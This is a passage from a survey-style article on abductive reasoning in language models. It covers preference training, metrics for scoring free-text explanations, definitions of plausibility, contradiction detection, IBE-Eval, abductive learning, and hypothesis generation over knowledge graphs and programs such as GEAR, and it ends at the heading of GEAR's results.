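Zhao and colleagues tested two remedies on GPT-2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2, with GPT-4 as the teacher. In one, GPT-2-XL writes the first few tokens of an explanation, GPT-4 finishes it, and GPT-2-XL trains on the result. The part GPT-2-XL writes grows by two tokens each round. The other uses only stored explanations from GPT-4 and trains GPT-2-XL to make them more probable and its own current attempts less probable.

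After ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-2-XL's explanations beat GPT-4's on 6 of 100 stories with unlikely outcomes. The first remedy raised this to 17 and the second to 12. On αNLG, each remedy raised the number of wins only from 13 to 14, which is too small a change to be meaningful with 100 stories.

Preference training also uses worse explanations alongside better ones. In a widely used version, direct preference optimization (DPO), each training example has a preferred hypothesis *h*₊ and a rejected one *h*₋. The score of a hypothesis is based on how much more probable it has become since training began:

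$$s(h) = \beta \log \frac{P_{\text{now}}(h \mid O)}{P_{\text{start}}(h \mid O)}$$

The constant β sets how strongly a change in probability affects the score. The two scores go into the same pairwise penalty that Zhu and colleagues used to rank ART's hypotheses, but here the penalty trains a model that writes explanations. With this penalty, the model can learn that one fluent explanation is better than another, which it can't learn directly from the loss *L*.

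Salimi and colleagues found that most work on abduction still relied on prompting or on imitating reference explanations. GEAR is an exception. It uses DPO without reference answers by scoring sets of hypotheses with automatic checks. The few reinforcement learning systems they found mostly produced formal hypotheses about databases of linked facts, where a program can compute the reward. When explanations are written in ordinary sentences, a person or system first has to judge which one is better.

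### How to score an explanation in free text

The easiest way to score a generated explanation is to count the words it shares with one that a person wrote. BLEU counts shared runs of up to four words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. BERTScore compares the vectors that BERT assigns to the words, so a synonym can also raise the score.

Word overlap can be a poor measure of whether two sentences agree in meaning. Suppose the reference for Jenny's story is "A thief broke into Jenny's house". "Nobody broke into Jenny's house" shares four consecutive words with it, while "A burglar ransacked the place" shares only "a". Counting shared words would give a higher score to the sentence that contradicts the reference.

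BLEU, which measures an explanation's overlap with reference explanations, was already an unreliable measure of quality in 2019. Human explanations in ART had a BLEU score of 8.25 out of 100, although workers judged 96% of them valid. Adding COMET's inferences as text slightly raised GPT-2's BLEU score, from 2.23 to 2.29, but lowered the share of valid explanations by four percentage points. In *Back to the Future*, fine-tuned GPT-2 had a BLEU score two and a half times as high as DeLorean's, although people rated the two almost equally coherent. Fine-tuning had probably taught GPT-2 to write like ART's workers, which raises overlap whether or not the explanations improve.

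Salimi and colleagues' survey shows the same disagreement among newer models. The last column gives the percentage of comparisons on ART in which a judge preferred the model's explanation to the human reference:

| Model | BLEU | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Beat the human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3.03 | 17.9 | 53.0 | 37.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 3.68 | 22.8 | 56.3 | 69.3% |
| Llama3.1 70B | 3.54 | 20.5 | 54.3 | 71.3% |
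| GPT-4o | 3.91 | 23.2 | 57.0 | 67.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.84 | 19.7 | 55.3 | 71.3% |

GPT-4o led on all three overlap measures, while GPT-5.4 and Llama3.1 70B tied for the most wins. GPT-5.4's ROUGE-L score was below the 25.6 that *Back to the Future* reported for fine-tuned GPT-2. The two studies may have used different stories, but in any case the lower score doesn't mean that GPT-2 explains stories better. On UNcommonsense, DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest BERTScore but beat the workers' explanations only 54.5% of the time, compared with 84.0% for GPT-5.4.

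ART's workers had to keep their sentences short and simple, so a judge may prefer a model's explanation because it says more. GPT-5.4's win rate of 71.3% therefore doesn't mean that it is better than people at working out what happened.

Human ratings also depend on what question raters are asked. People judged 96% of ART's human-written explanations valid when answering yes or no, but such explanations averaged 0.783 when workers rated their coherence. Raters also disagree. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement, was 0.44 in *Back to the Future* and between 0.43 and 0.55 in Zhao and colleagues' main comparisons.

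*AbductionBench*, by Salimi and colleagues, uses a stricter model judge. The judge compares each explanation with a single gold answer and scores it either 1 or 0. An explanation gets 1 if it identifies the same cause, even in different words, and 0 if it names another cause, doesn't commit to one, or adds a mechanism that contradicts the gold answer.

By this standard, the eight language models averaged only 38.2% when writing explanations for ART, compared with 84.5% when choosing between two. Salimi and colleagues take this as evidence that proposing an explanation is harder than recognising one. That is probably true, but these scores exaggerate the difference. Random guessing gets 50% on the two-choice task, while a good written explanation can score 0 because it differs from the gold answer. If the gold answer for Jenny's mess is a thief, the judge must reject an explanation that blames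 a dog, however well it fits the story. If a story had four equally good explanations, a system that always wrote one of them at random would match the gold answer only 25% of the time.

GPT-5.4's 71.3% in the survey is consistent with the 38.2% average in *AbductionBench*. The first figure is how often a judge preferred the model's explanation, and the second is how often models named the same cause as the gold answer. The two studies also tested different models, and the *AbductionBench* average includes some very small ones.

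*AbductionBench* reports much less discouraging results on UNcommonsense. The models averaged 60.7%, and the best, GPT-5.6-Luna, reached 78.7%. The gold answer may be easier to match on this dataset because a strange outcome rules out most ordinary explanations. For example, almost any explanation of why the friend was offended has to involve something wrong with the tacos or with Scott's behaviour. The judge may also be more lenient on these stories. Salimi and colleagues reviewed random samples of its verdicts and revised its instructions, but they didn't systematically measure how often it was right.

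Writing out the reasoning first didn't help on UNcommonsense. GPT-5.6-Luna's score stayed at 78.7%, and the score of Gemma-4-31B, a smaller model from Google, fell from 66.0% to 58.0%. Longer reasoning may have led Gemma to worse explanations, or to good ones that differed from the gold answer. The scoring doesn't distinguish between these cases.

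## Can plausibility be defined without checking for contradictions?

To grade explanations, researchers need some idea of what makes one plausible. *Can Language Models perform Abductive Commonsense Reasoning?* (Kim, 2022), a report for a university course, gives the usual working definition for ART, in which a plausible hypothesis is likely and contradicts neither the earlier observation nor the later one.

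This definition leaves "likely" undefined. If it means having a high posterior probability, the ban on contradictions is redundant, because a hypothesis that contradicts an observation has a posterior of zero. The ban matters if "likely" means that a language model would readily generate the sentence, because models can generate fluent sentences that contradict the story.

### Four candidate definitions

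The simplest definition ignores likelihood and counts a hypothesis as plausible if it contradicts nothing known. Kim imagines someone who locks every window and door before going out, then returns to find the house open and all the furniture broken. A thief is a better explanation than a bird flying through the house, but the bird explanation contradicts neither observation, since the bird could have flown in once the house was open. An irrelevant statement such as "the owner has a brother" doesn't contradict them either.

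A second definition equates plausibility with high probability given the observations, which is how Bhagavatula and colleagues define the goal of αNLI. By this standard, "Jenny walked through her front door" is more plausible than "a thief broke in", because it is almost certain given that she came home and saw the mess. But it doesn't explain the mess. ART mostly avoids this problem because its workers wrote their sentences to connect the two observations. The most probable sentence is therefore the best explanation only when the choice is limited to sentences that would explain the observation if they were true.

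We could instead require the observation to follow from the hypothesis. This rules out the front door, but it is too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. In one ART story, Nikki wants candy and is later very mad at her mother. Her mother's refusal to buy any is a good explanation, but it doesn't entail that Nikki got mad, since some children would have taken the refusal calmly. "Nikki was furious with both her parents" does entail that she was mad at her mother, but it doesn't explain why. As we would expect, a system designed for entailment did poorly on ART.

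The last candidate is human preference, which Zhao and colleagues used to compare explanations of unlikely outcomes. But preference can depend on what people know. In one of their examples, someone tries out a massage chair and develops small, itchy red welts on their back, possibly because of vibratory urticaria, a rare allergic reaction to vibration. Most people have never heard of this condition and would probably prefer a more familiar explanation, while a dermatologist might take it seriously. Preference also gives no clear answer when people disagree. *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* reports that disagreements about what follows from a text often persist when researchers collect more ratings or change how much context the raters see. It recommends that models predict the whole spread of human judgments instead of a single answer.

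### Wrong explanations that contradict nothing

Bhagavatula and colleagues examined how much of ART depends on spotting a clash with the story. For 1,000 random test items, they showed workers the wrong hypothesis and asked where, if anywhere, it broke the story. They then compared BERT's accuracy on each group:

| Problem with the wrong hypothesis | Share of items | BERT, fully connected | BERT, linear chain |
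|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely to follow the beginning | 32.5% | 73.6% | 71.6% |
| Fits the beginning but is unlikely to come before the ending | 45.3% | 69.0% | 70.5% |
| Fits both, but is less plausible than the right answer | 22.2% | 62.5% | 58.5% |

A system that detected every break in the first two groups, with no false alarms, would get those 77.8% of items right and half of the rest by guessing, for a total of 88.9%. A pure consistency check would do worse, because the workers counted a transition as broken even when it was only unlikely. For example, they would count a bird in a locked house as a break, although it is possible.

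BERT did worst where both hypotheses made a coherent story. Giving it both observations together seemed to help most on these stories, as it should when the hypotheses differ only in how well they connect the observations. But the gain of four percentage points is about nine stories, so it could easily be chance.

### Explanations that miss the point of the story

Ignoring contradictions doesn't work either. Kim ran fine-tuned GPT-2 on αNLG, alone and with the two forms of COMET's commonsense inferences, and collected examples of its errors.

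For the story about Nikki, GPT-2 alone wrote that she got candy from her mom. Kim attributes this to weakness with negation, since a reader infers that Nikki did not get what she wanted. Kim also says that all three versions gave her the candy, but in the outputs Kim lists, only GPT-2 without COMET did. With COMET's help, the model wrote that she got out of the deli or went to the store for some candy.

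In another story, Sam wants to save up for a computer and is later devastated to come home to an empty box. All three versions wrote that Sam hadn't saved enough money. That might explain why Sam was upset, but not the empty box. Kim suggests that Sam saved the money and bought a computer, but the seller was a fraud. In a third story, a cat suns itself in the light from a window and then sleeps there for two hours. GPT-2 alone wrote that the cat was sleeping in a shady spot.

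These are all bad explanations, but a strict consistency check would catch at most the last one. Nikki could have got the candy and been angry about something else. Sam could have failed to save enough money and come home to an empty box for an unrelated reason. Even the cat's sunny spot could have become shady as the sun moved. The sentences about Nikki and the cat are odd because they conflict with what a reader would normally expect, while the sentence about Sam doesn't explain why the box was empty.

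### Why the check is hard in ordinary language

A logic program can check for contradictions because someone has written down its background knowledge, but most of the knowledge a story depends on is unwritten. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025) studies this problem using plot holes, in particular events that contradict facts the story has already established. The paper points out that a definition based only on what the story states is incomplete, because readers often need world knowledge to notice the contradiction.

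Even apparently clear contradictions depend on unstated assumptions. *NLI under the Microscope* (2025) gives the example of "A little girl in a lush green field" and "A little girl rides her ox in a desert". These sentences contradict each other only if they describe the same girl at the same moment. The premises in that dataset are photo captions, so readers assume they do. ART's sentences describe different moments, and something has usually changed in between. Jenny's house was clean when she left and messy when she returned, a change that needs explaining but isn't a contradiction.

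The biggest difficulty is that most background knowledge consists of defaults, which are rules that usually hold but have exceptions. An inference based on a default is called defeasible, because new information can defeat it. In 2020 Rachel Rudinger and colleagues introduced a task for such inferences, δ-NLI, in which a system reads a premise, a conclusion and an update, and decides whether the update strengthens or weakens the conclusion. For example, if a group of people are sitting around a rectangular table, they are probably having a work meeting. Learning that they are toddlers makes this much less likely, although it does not contradict the premise.

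A good explanation may have to override a default. In one of Zhao and colleagues' stories, Cameron tries sushi for the first time and dislikes it, but wants to stay and eat more. The explanation is that he doesn't want to disappoint his partner, who was excited about sharing the meal. This overrides the default that people stop eating food they dislike, but keeps the stated fact that Cameron disliked the sushi. A checker that treated the default as a strict rule would classify the story itself as contradictory, whatever the explanation, while one that ignored defaults would accept that Nikki was angry because her mother gave her candy.

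The same problem affects the rain hypothesis, which a logic program rejects if the road is dry. A person might keep it, because a road can dry in the sun while the grass beside it stays wet. The hypothesis's plausibility then depends on the probability that the road dried so quickly.

### IBE-Eval: measuring four explanatory virtues

Dalal, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models*, tried to break plausibility down into properties that a program can measure. Their system, IBE-Eval, answers multiple-choice questions about causes and effects. In one example, a balloon expanded, and the two possible causes are "I blew into it" and "I pricked it". IBE-Eval works in three steps:

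1. A language model writes an explanation for each option as a chain of if-then statements, along with the assumption behind each one. For blowing, the chain is that blowing into a balloon inflates it, and that a balloon expands when it inflates.
2. Other programs measure four properties of each explanation: consistency, parsimony, coherence and uncertainty.
3. A linear regression, fitted on about 1,000 questions with known answers, combines the measurements into one score. The option whose explanation scores higher is the answer.

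To measure consistency, GPT-3.5 translates the explanation into Prolog, a logic programming language. A solver then tries to prove the conclusion from the premise and the if-then rules. It matches near-synonyms by comparing word vectors. An explanation scores one if the solver finds a proof and zero if it doesn't.

Parsimony, or simplicity, has two measures. "Depth" is the number of rules the proof uses, and "drift" is the number of nouns in the explanation that appear in neither the premise nor the conclusion. Lower is better for both. But an explanation without a proof gets a depth of zero, so depth alone can make a failed explanation look like the simplest.

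Coherence measures how believable the individual steps are. For each of the *n* steps, an NLI model gives one score for how strongly the "if" part entails the "then" part, *e*ᵢ, and another for how strongly it contradicts it, *c*ᵢ. The coherence of the explanation is the average difference:

$$\text{coherence} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(e_i - c_i)$$

Finally, a classifier trained on statements of scientific findings rates how uncertain the wording sounds. Phrases such as "might be" and "probably" raise the score, and Dalal and colleagues expected models' explanations to contain more hedging when they supported the wrong option.

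They tested IBE-Eval on 500 questions from each of two datasets, COPA and E-CARE, with explanations written by GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2. Averaging the six results gives the following accuracies:

| Method | Average accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0% | – |
| GPT-3.5 as a judge | 54.2% | 43–63% |
| Consistency only | 53.3% | 51–55% |
| Consistency and depth | 60.2% | 53–67% |
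| The same, with drift | 67.2% | 65–72% |
| The same, with coherence | 70.5% | 68–73% |
| The same, with uncertainty (full IBE-Eval) | 73.0% | 70–77% |
| People | 93.2% | 90–100% |

The full system's choices also correlated better with human judgments than GPT-3.5's did (0.64 compared with 0.31). Two of the paper's authors made those judgments, on a sample of 100 pairs of explanations. GPT-3.5 is also a weak judge by current standards.

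Consistency improved on chance by only about three points. Language models were good at rationalising, and wrote provable explanations for wrong answers about as often as for right ones. To support the wrong answer "I pricked it", a model need only add a rule that pricked balloons fill with air, and the solver can then prove that the balloon expanded. Dalal and colleagues conclude that consistency by itself is a weak sign of plausibility.

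But they use "consistency" to mean entailment. Their solver tests whether the conclusion follows, which is the first condition in the logical definition of an explanation. It doesn't test the second, that the explanation must not contradict background knowledge. The result therefore shows that a provable explanation isn't necessarily plausible, but it doesn't show that checking for contradictions is useless.

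In IBE-Eval, the term *c*ᵢ in the coherence score comes closest to a contradiction check. Adding coherence improved accuracy by between one and six points, though some of this gain came from the entailment term. The score compares only the two halves of each step, and averaging can hide a serious error. An explanation with four steps that score 0.9 and one contradictory step that scores −0.9 has a coherence of 0.54, so it would score higher than an explanation whose five steps all score 0.5.

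Adding up scores for different virtues creates a similar problem, because high scores for brevity and confidence can offset a contradiction. Bayes' rule avoids this by multiplying the prior and the likelihood, so an explanation that gets zero for either gets zero overall. Salimi and colleagues list consistency alongside simplicity, coherence and predictive power as possible criteria for choosing an explanation. How much a contradiction counts against an explanation then depends on whether a system adds or multiplies the scores.

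Hedging was the strongest single predictor of a wrong answer, probably because the language model's wording reflected information it already had about which option was right. If so, IBE-Eval gets part of its accuracy from a judgment the model learned in training, not from an independent measure of explanatory quality.

### How well current models find contradictions

Models are now good at recognising conflicts between texts they are given. In tests reported in *ConflictScore* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini was right in 92.8% of cases about whether pieces of evidence conflicted. It found 90.1% of the conflicts and wrongly reported a conflict in about 3.8% of the cases that had none.

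Even a low rate of false alarms adds up when a hypothesis has to pass many checks. Suppose a system compares a good explanation with 20 background facts, and each comparison has a 3.8% chance of a false alarm. If the errors are independent, the system will wrongly report at least one contradiction about 54% of the time. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, and irrelevant facts may cause fewer false alarms. Still, a system that rejected a hypothesis at the first reported conflict would probably lose many good ones.

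A system also has to find the statements worth comparing. In *CLASH*, Sami, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for contradictions in collections of workplace policies and contracts. One collection had 1,755 clauses, which makes about 1.5 million pairs. Their system first retrieves clauses on related subjects. A language model also writes an imaginary contradiction of each clause, and the system favours real clauses that resemble it, to find those that disagree. A small model screens the resulting pairs, and a second stage rechecks each remaining pair with the five clauses before and after each clause.

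The surrounding clauses matter because policies often state a general rule and then an exception, and without the exception the rule may seem to contradict a clause elsewhere. Supplying this context reduced false alarms in the second stage from 29 to 5. Sami and colleagues measured overall performance with F1, which combines the share of reported contradictions that are real with the share of real contradictions that are found. A perfect system scores 1. CLASH scored between 0.840 and 0.921, while an NLI classifier and a language model given whole documents scored at most 0.340 in matched comparisons.

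Sami and colleagues wrote one side of each contradiction in the two labelled policy collections, and naturally occurring ones may be subtler. But CLASH also found five contradictions that nobody had planted, three in a university's regulations and two in a US federal agency's personnel policies. A more basic limit is that CLASH compares clauses two at a time, so it can miss a contradiction among three statements when any two of them can be true together, as with "it rained", "rain wets the road" and "the road is dry".

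Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, tested models on contradictions of this kind, which appear only after several steps of inference. They gave 16 open-weight models a fact and a chain of rules with random names, such as "if A then B" and "if B then C", and asked whether the last item in the chain was true. Most models were nearly perfect even with chains of 128 rules. They then added a statement that contradicted the second step of a five-rule chain, which changed the expected answer to "Indeterminate". Models tuned to follow instructions scored close to zero, while models trained to reason at length did better but remained unreliable.

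These scores probably understate what the models could detect. The prompt allowed "Indeterminate" as an answer but didn't tell models to use it when the premises conflicted. "True" would also be defensible in classical logic, since contradictory premises entail everything. The largest model had 27 billion parameters, so the results are also weak evidence about the best commercial models. But they show that a model can follow a chain of rules perfectly and still answer without accounting for a contradiction along the way.

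A model may detect a conflict without revising its conclusion. In *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026), nine models received default rules about made-up things, followed by updates that could confirm or defeat a conclusion. After each update, the model classified the conclusion as still holding or not, and the update as strengthening it, weakening it or having no effect. When an update defeated a conclusion that GPT-5-mini had accepted, the model correctly labelled the update as weakening 95.4% of the time, but gave the right verdict on the conclusion only 20.3% of the time. GPT-5.1 gave the right verdict only 3.5% of the time.

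Other models did much better. Gemma-4-31B's accuracy on default rules was only nine percentage points lower when an update opposed its current belief than when it supported it. For Qwen3-32B, the difference was 67 points when it answered directly but less than one point when it reasoned at length first. But reasoning isn't a complete solution, because GPT-5-mini is also a reasoning model and its difference was 67 points. Question order also mattered: when Sadhu and colleagues asked about the update's effect first, Gemma-4-31B correctly labelled only 26.4% of opposing updates as weakening, down from 97.0%.

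### A separate check or a learned probability?

The best argument against a separate check for contradictions is that a good probability estimate already includes one. Such an estimate also lowers the probability of a hypothesis that conflicts with a default without ruling it out, so it handles Cameron's sushi better than a strict rule would. Learned systems have also become good at choosing explanations in ART without a separate check, and many of the wrong answers there contradict nothing, so a check would not eliminate them.

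But the laws of probability describe ideal estimates, and a neural network's outputs don't have to obey them. A model's verdict doesn't always take account of conflicts the model can recognise. GPT-5-mini sometimes labels an update as weakening a conclusion but keeps the conclusion, even though the update defeats it. A separate check would make the conflict explicit and show a person which statements were involved. None of these studies measures how much adding such a check helps a system choose explanations, so its practical value remains uncertain.

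Plausibility can probably be defined without a separate ban on contradictions, as the posterior probability of a hypothesis that would explain the observation if it were true. The ban follows from this definition, but a system that estimates plausibility badly may still benefit from an explicit check. The check seems most useful where the facts are written down, as in a set of policies, and it can be exact when the hypothesis is a program that a computer can run. For everyday stories, it would make more sense to reject a hypothesis only when it contradicts a stated fact. A conflict with a default assumption should lower the hypothesis's score by an amount that depends on how common exceptions are.

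## What changes when a program can check the hypothesis?

A computer can test a hypothesis exactly if the hypothesis is in a formal language, such as logical rules, a database query or code, but common sense is lost. *From Reasoning to Learning* (He and Chen, 2025), a survey of how language models discover hypotheses, illustrates this with "Sam is a dragon". An English reader may conclude that Sam is dangerous, while a Chinese reader may conclude that Sam brings good fortune and a rich harvest. In code, Sam is an object of the type "dragon", and the program can use only what the programmer wrote about dragons, for example that they fly, but everyone who runs it gets the same conclusion.

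The test is simplest when the hypothesis is a function from inputs to outputs. A deterministic function gives only one output for each input, so it can't contradict itself. If it gives the observed output for every observed input, it can't contradict the observations either. Entailment and consistency, which are separate conditions in the logical definition of an explanation, then become one test, which a computer performs by running the function. With background knowledge, the two conditions are separate again, because a function can reproduce the observations and still contradict that knowledge.

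### Abductive learning

Zhi-Hua Zhou's group at Nanjing University used logical abduction to train a neural network on data that lacked the necessary labels. They took the idea from the decipherment of Mayan numerals, which Dai, Xu and colleagues (2018) recount in *Tunneling Neural Perception and Logic Reasoning through Abductive Learning*. A tablet from Palenque records spans of time and the dates that result from them, so calendar arithmetic can expose a misread numeral. Charles Bowditch first read one numeral as a 9, because 9 was usual in that position, but the dates were inconsistent. He then tried numbers with similar signs until the whole tablet was consistent.

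*Bridging Machine Learning and Logical Reasoning by Abductive Learning* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives a machine a similar puzzle. Each example is a row of handwritten symbols (0, 1, + and =) with a label that shows only whether the row is a correct equation. The machine isn't told which image shows which symbol or what "+" does, which could be ordinary binary addition or some other operation. Its background knowledge is that equations have the form X + Y = Z, that numbers are strings of 0s and 1s, and that calculation goes digit by digit from the right.

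The machine therefore has to infer a reading of the images, *p*(*x*), and a set of calculation rules, Δ. Together with the background knowledge *B*, they should entail the label *y* of each equation:

$$B \cup \Delta \cup p(x) \models y$$

This is hard because each half depends on the other. The rules can't be learned from misread symbols, and nobody can correct the symbols without knowing the rules. Abductive learning starts with bad guesses at both and improves them in turns:

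1. The untrained network reads five images, from an equation labelled correct, as 1 1 1 1 1.
2. A logic program looks for calculation rules that would make this a correct equation. There are none, because the row has no + or =.
3. A search procedure guesses which symbols the network misread and replaces them with blanks, giving 1 _ 1 _ 1.
4. The logic program fills the blanks to get 1 + 1 = 1, and assumes the rule that 1 + 1 gives 1.
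5. The network trains on the corrected reading, which helps it to tell + and = from the other symbols. The process then starts again with more equations.

The equation 1 + 1 = 1 is false in ordinary arithmetic but true if "+" means "or". If "or" is the wrong guess for "+", other equations should conflict with it.

The search procedure may replace only a few symbols at a time, two in the 2018 version. Without this limit, the logic program could replace every symbol and write any equation its rules allow. The result would always be consistent but unrelated to the images. Consistency is useful here only because the hypothesis must also stay close to the symbols the network recognized.

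The system looks for the reading and rules consistent with as many training examples as possible. Checking all the examples at once would take too long, so it works on small samples, which had five to ten equations in the 2018 version. Rules that fit a sample may be incomplete. For example, 1 + 10 = 11 and 11 + 100 = 111 need only the rule that 1 + 0 gives 1. The 2019 system therefore keeps 50 sets of rules from different samples. It records which sets agree with each equation's label, and a second small network learns from this record how to judge new equations.

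Dai and colleagues compared the system with three kinds of neural network, including a Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The three networks did worse, and their accuracy fell towards chance as the equations got longer. Abductive learning stayed much more accurate, and it did about as well when trained on only the 1,200 shortest equations, with five to eight symbols, as on all 6,600, which had up to 26. In a separate test, the task was to judge whether any pieces on a chessboard attacked one another. Versions of abductive learning that were given the rules of chess moves were right about 98% of the time, compared with 74% for an ordinary image network.

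These comparisons favour abductive learning, because the other networks had to work out the structure of an equation or the moves of a queen from examples alone. The comparisons show that a network can benefit from written knowledge without anyone labelling the individual symbols, but not that abduction is the best way to supply that knowledge. Abductive learning also beat 40 human volunteers on the equations, although the volunteers had a simplified version with only ten. The volunteers reported no trouble telling the symbols apart. Their mistakes came from checking whether the rules were consistent, which machines do better.

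### Queries that explain a set of things

A knowledge graph stores facts as labelled links between pairs of entities, such as "hydroxychloroquine treats lupus". In abduction over a graph, the observation is a set of entities, and the hypothesis is a description that picks them out. *Controllable Logical Hypothesis Generation for Abductive Reasoning in Knowledge Graphs* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of lupus, antiphospholipid syndrome and Sjögren's syndrome. One hypothesis is that they are chronic autoimmune diseases that produce autoantibodies. Another is that they are autoimmune diseases that hydroxychloroquine can treat.

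The hypothesis takes the form of a query with one open variable, *x*, which stands for the entities to be explained:

$$H(x) = \exists y_1 \cdots \exists y_k \, (c_1 \text{ or } c_2 \text{ or } \cdots \text{ or } c_n)$$

Each *c* is a series of links joined by "and", any of which may be negated. For the second hypothesis, the query could be "*x* is an autoimmune disease, and hydroxychloroquine treats *x*". The variables *y*₁ to *y*ₖ stand for unnamed entities in the query, such as "some gene that raises the risk of *x*". Running the query returns every entity in the graph that fits. For a perfect hypothesis, these are exactly the observed entities.

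Researchers can produce training examples without human labels by generating a random query, running it, and using the entities it returns as the observation. A language model then learns to write the query when given the entities. But this training has the same weakness as training on ART's explanations, because it penalises the model for writing a different query that returns the same entities.

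Jiaxin Bai and colleagues introduced the task in 2024 and added a second stage of training that avoids this problem. Their method, RLF-KG, uses reinforcement learning and runs each query the model writes. The reward is the Jaccard overlap between the entities the query returns, [*H*], and the observed ones, *O*:

$$\text{Jaccard} = \frac{|[H] \cap O|}{|[H] \cup O|}$$

The numerator counts the entities in both sets, and the denominator counts those in at least one. Any query that returns the right entities gets the full reward, whatever its wording.

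Gao and colleagues found that this reward was too sensitive, because one small mistake in a query can change its results a great deal. Their system, CtrlHGen, mixes the Jaccard score with two more lenient ones. The Dice score divides twice the number of shared entities by the combined size of the two sets, and the Overlap score divides the number of shared entities by the size of the smaller set. For the three diseases, the scores would be:

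| What the query returns | Jaccard | Dice | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three diseases | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The three diseases and one other | 0.75 | 0.86 | 1 |
| Only two of the three | 0.67 | 0.80 | 1 |
| The three diseases and 27 others | 0.10 | 0.18 | 1 |

Dice and Jaccard always rank queries in the same order, but Dice penalizes near misses less. A query that returns every entity in the graph would get a perfect Overlap score, so Overlap would be useless as the only reward.

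A second problem is that too many hypotheses fit. Even in DBpedia50, a small graph with 24,624 entities and 351 kinds of link, an observation has about 50 reasonable hypotheses on average. CtrlHGen therefore lets the user require, for example, that the hypothesis mention a certain drug or use exactly two kinds of link. A separate reward is 1 if the hypothesis meets the requirement and 0 if it doesn't.

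Long queries have the opposite problem, because few fit any given observation. To help the model learn them, CtrlHGen splits each long training query into simpler parts, runs the parts, and adds them and their results to the training data. In tests on three graphs, CtrlHGen met users' conditions more often than earlier methods and recovered the observed entities more accurately.

A model can also revise a query after a check shows which parts are weak. *One Hypothesis Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces HypoAgent, in which a small trained model proposes a query and the system checks how well each part of it covers the observed entities. The system then examines the links around the weak parts, and a second agent uses this evidence to rewrite the query or change the conditions for the next attempt. On three graphs, two of them biomedical, HypoAgent did better than writing a query in one step.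 The paper reports that large language models revise explanations readily in ordinary language but can't reliably revise a formal query, which is why HypoAgent uses the small trained model.

All these scores are exact only relative to the graph, and graphs are incomplete. If nobody has entered the link between hydroxychloroquine and Sjögren's syndrome, the query about the drug gets a lower score even though it is true. Researchers therefore treat a missing link as unknown instead of false, and hide part of the graph during training.

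The scores also measure whether a query picks out the right entities, not whether it explains them. Three diseases may all respond to hydroxychloroquine, but the drug doesn't cause them. Salimi and colleagues make a similar criticism of the rewards in RLF-KG and CtrlHGen. They find the rewards practical but narrow, and say that other qualities of a good explanation are only weakly specified.

### One missing fact or all of them

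The datasets ProofWriter (2021) and AbductionRules (2022) test a more traditional kind of logical abduction. The model reads facts and rules in simple English, along with a statement that doesn't follow from them, and must supply a missing fact that would make the statement provable.

In Salimi and colleagues' April 2026 tests, GPT-5.4 scored 99.6% on AbductionRules but only 21.5% on ProofWriter. The main reason is probably that ProofWriter had a stricter standard for a correct answer. The model had to give only one missing fact on AbductionRules, while on ProofWriter it had to list every fact that would be enough by itself to explain the observation, and an answer counted only if the whole list was right.

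Suppose the rules are that wet grass is slippery and that rain and the sprinkler each wet the grass. Any one of the facts "the grass is wet", "it rained" and "the sprinkler was on" would be enough to prove that the grass is slippery. A model that gives only the first two scores zero for accuracy, but its F1, which gives credit for partly correct lists, would be 80 out of 100. GPT-5.4's F1 on ProofWriter was 61.6, so it often found some of the facts when it missed others or added wrong ones. The two measures can also rank models differently. GPT-4o had nearly twice the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B (14.0% compared with 7.5%) but a lower F1 (34.5 compared with 39.8).

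GPT-5.4 scored 70.8% on NeuLR, a third dataset of this kind, even though each answer is a single missing fact, so the length of the list isn't the only difficulty. The ProofWriter problems also included proofs of up to five steps, and models were told not to explain their reasoning, which may have lowered their scores.

None of these prompts included an instruction to avoid contradicting the given facts. The tasks therefore mainly test entailment, and a model can do well on them without checking for contradictions.

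### GEAR: scoring a set of hypotheses

ProofWriter tests whether a model can find every explanation in a small, closed world, but nobody can list every correct answer when the hypotheses are programs. In *GEAR*, He, Wu and colleagues (2025) propose scoring the whole set of programs a model writes, without comparing them with a gold answer. They prefer Peirce's view of abduction, as forming hypotheses, over inference to the best explanation, because inference to the best explanation doesn't specify what "best" means.

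In GEAR, each observation is an input paired with an output, and each hypothesis is a function *f*. The evaluation runs every function on a large set of other inputs, the sample space *S*, and measures three properties.

Consistency means that the function gives the right output for every observation. One wrong output is enough to fail.

Generalizability is the share of inputs in *S* for which the function gives any output at all. He and colleagues take this from Karl Popper, who valued theories that risk more predictions. Suppose the observations are that 1, 10 and 100 each give 1. Four functions fit:

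- a lookup table that contains only these three pairs
- reversing the digits, which turns 100 into 001, or 1
- dividing the number by itself
- always answering 1

The hypotheses are ordered from least to most general. The table works for three numbers, reversal for all non-negative whole numbers, division for every number except zero, and the constant for every number. The order depends on the inputs. If they include lists and strings of text, reversal becomes more general than division, because a program can reverse lists and strings but can't divide them by themselves.

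Diversity measures how much the consistent functions disagree. It has two parts, both based on the set *P* of input-output pairs that each function produces on *S*. The first, γ, is the average number of different outputs per input:

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{|S|}\left|\bigcup_{f} P_f\right|$$

If all the functions agree everywhere, γ is 1. If *m* functions disagree on every input, γ is *m*. The second, β, is the average Jaccard distance between two functions:

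$$\beta = \operatorname{average}_{i<j}\left(1 - \frac{|P_i \cap P_j|}{|P_i \cup P_j|}\right)$$

He and colleagues work through an example in which *S* contains only 0, 1 and 2:

| Input | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |

The first function could be "add one", and the second "add one, but never go above two". Both give an output for every input, so each has a generalizability of 1. Together they produce four different input-output pairs for three inputs, so γ is 4/3. They share two of the four pairs, so β is 1 − 2/4, or 1/2.

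These measures compare what the hypotheses predict. A program that always gives the same output as another adds nothing to diversity, even if its code looks different.

### What GEAR found

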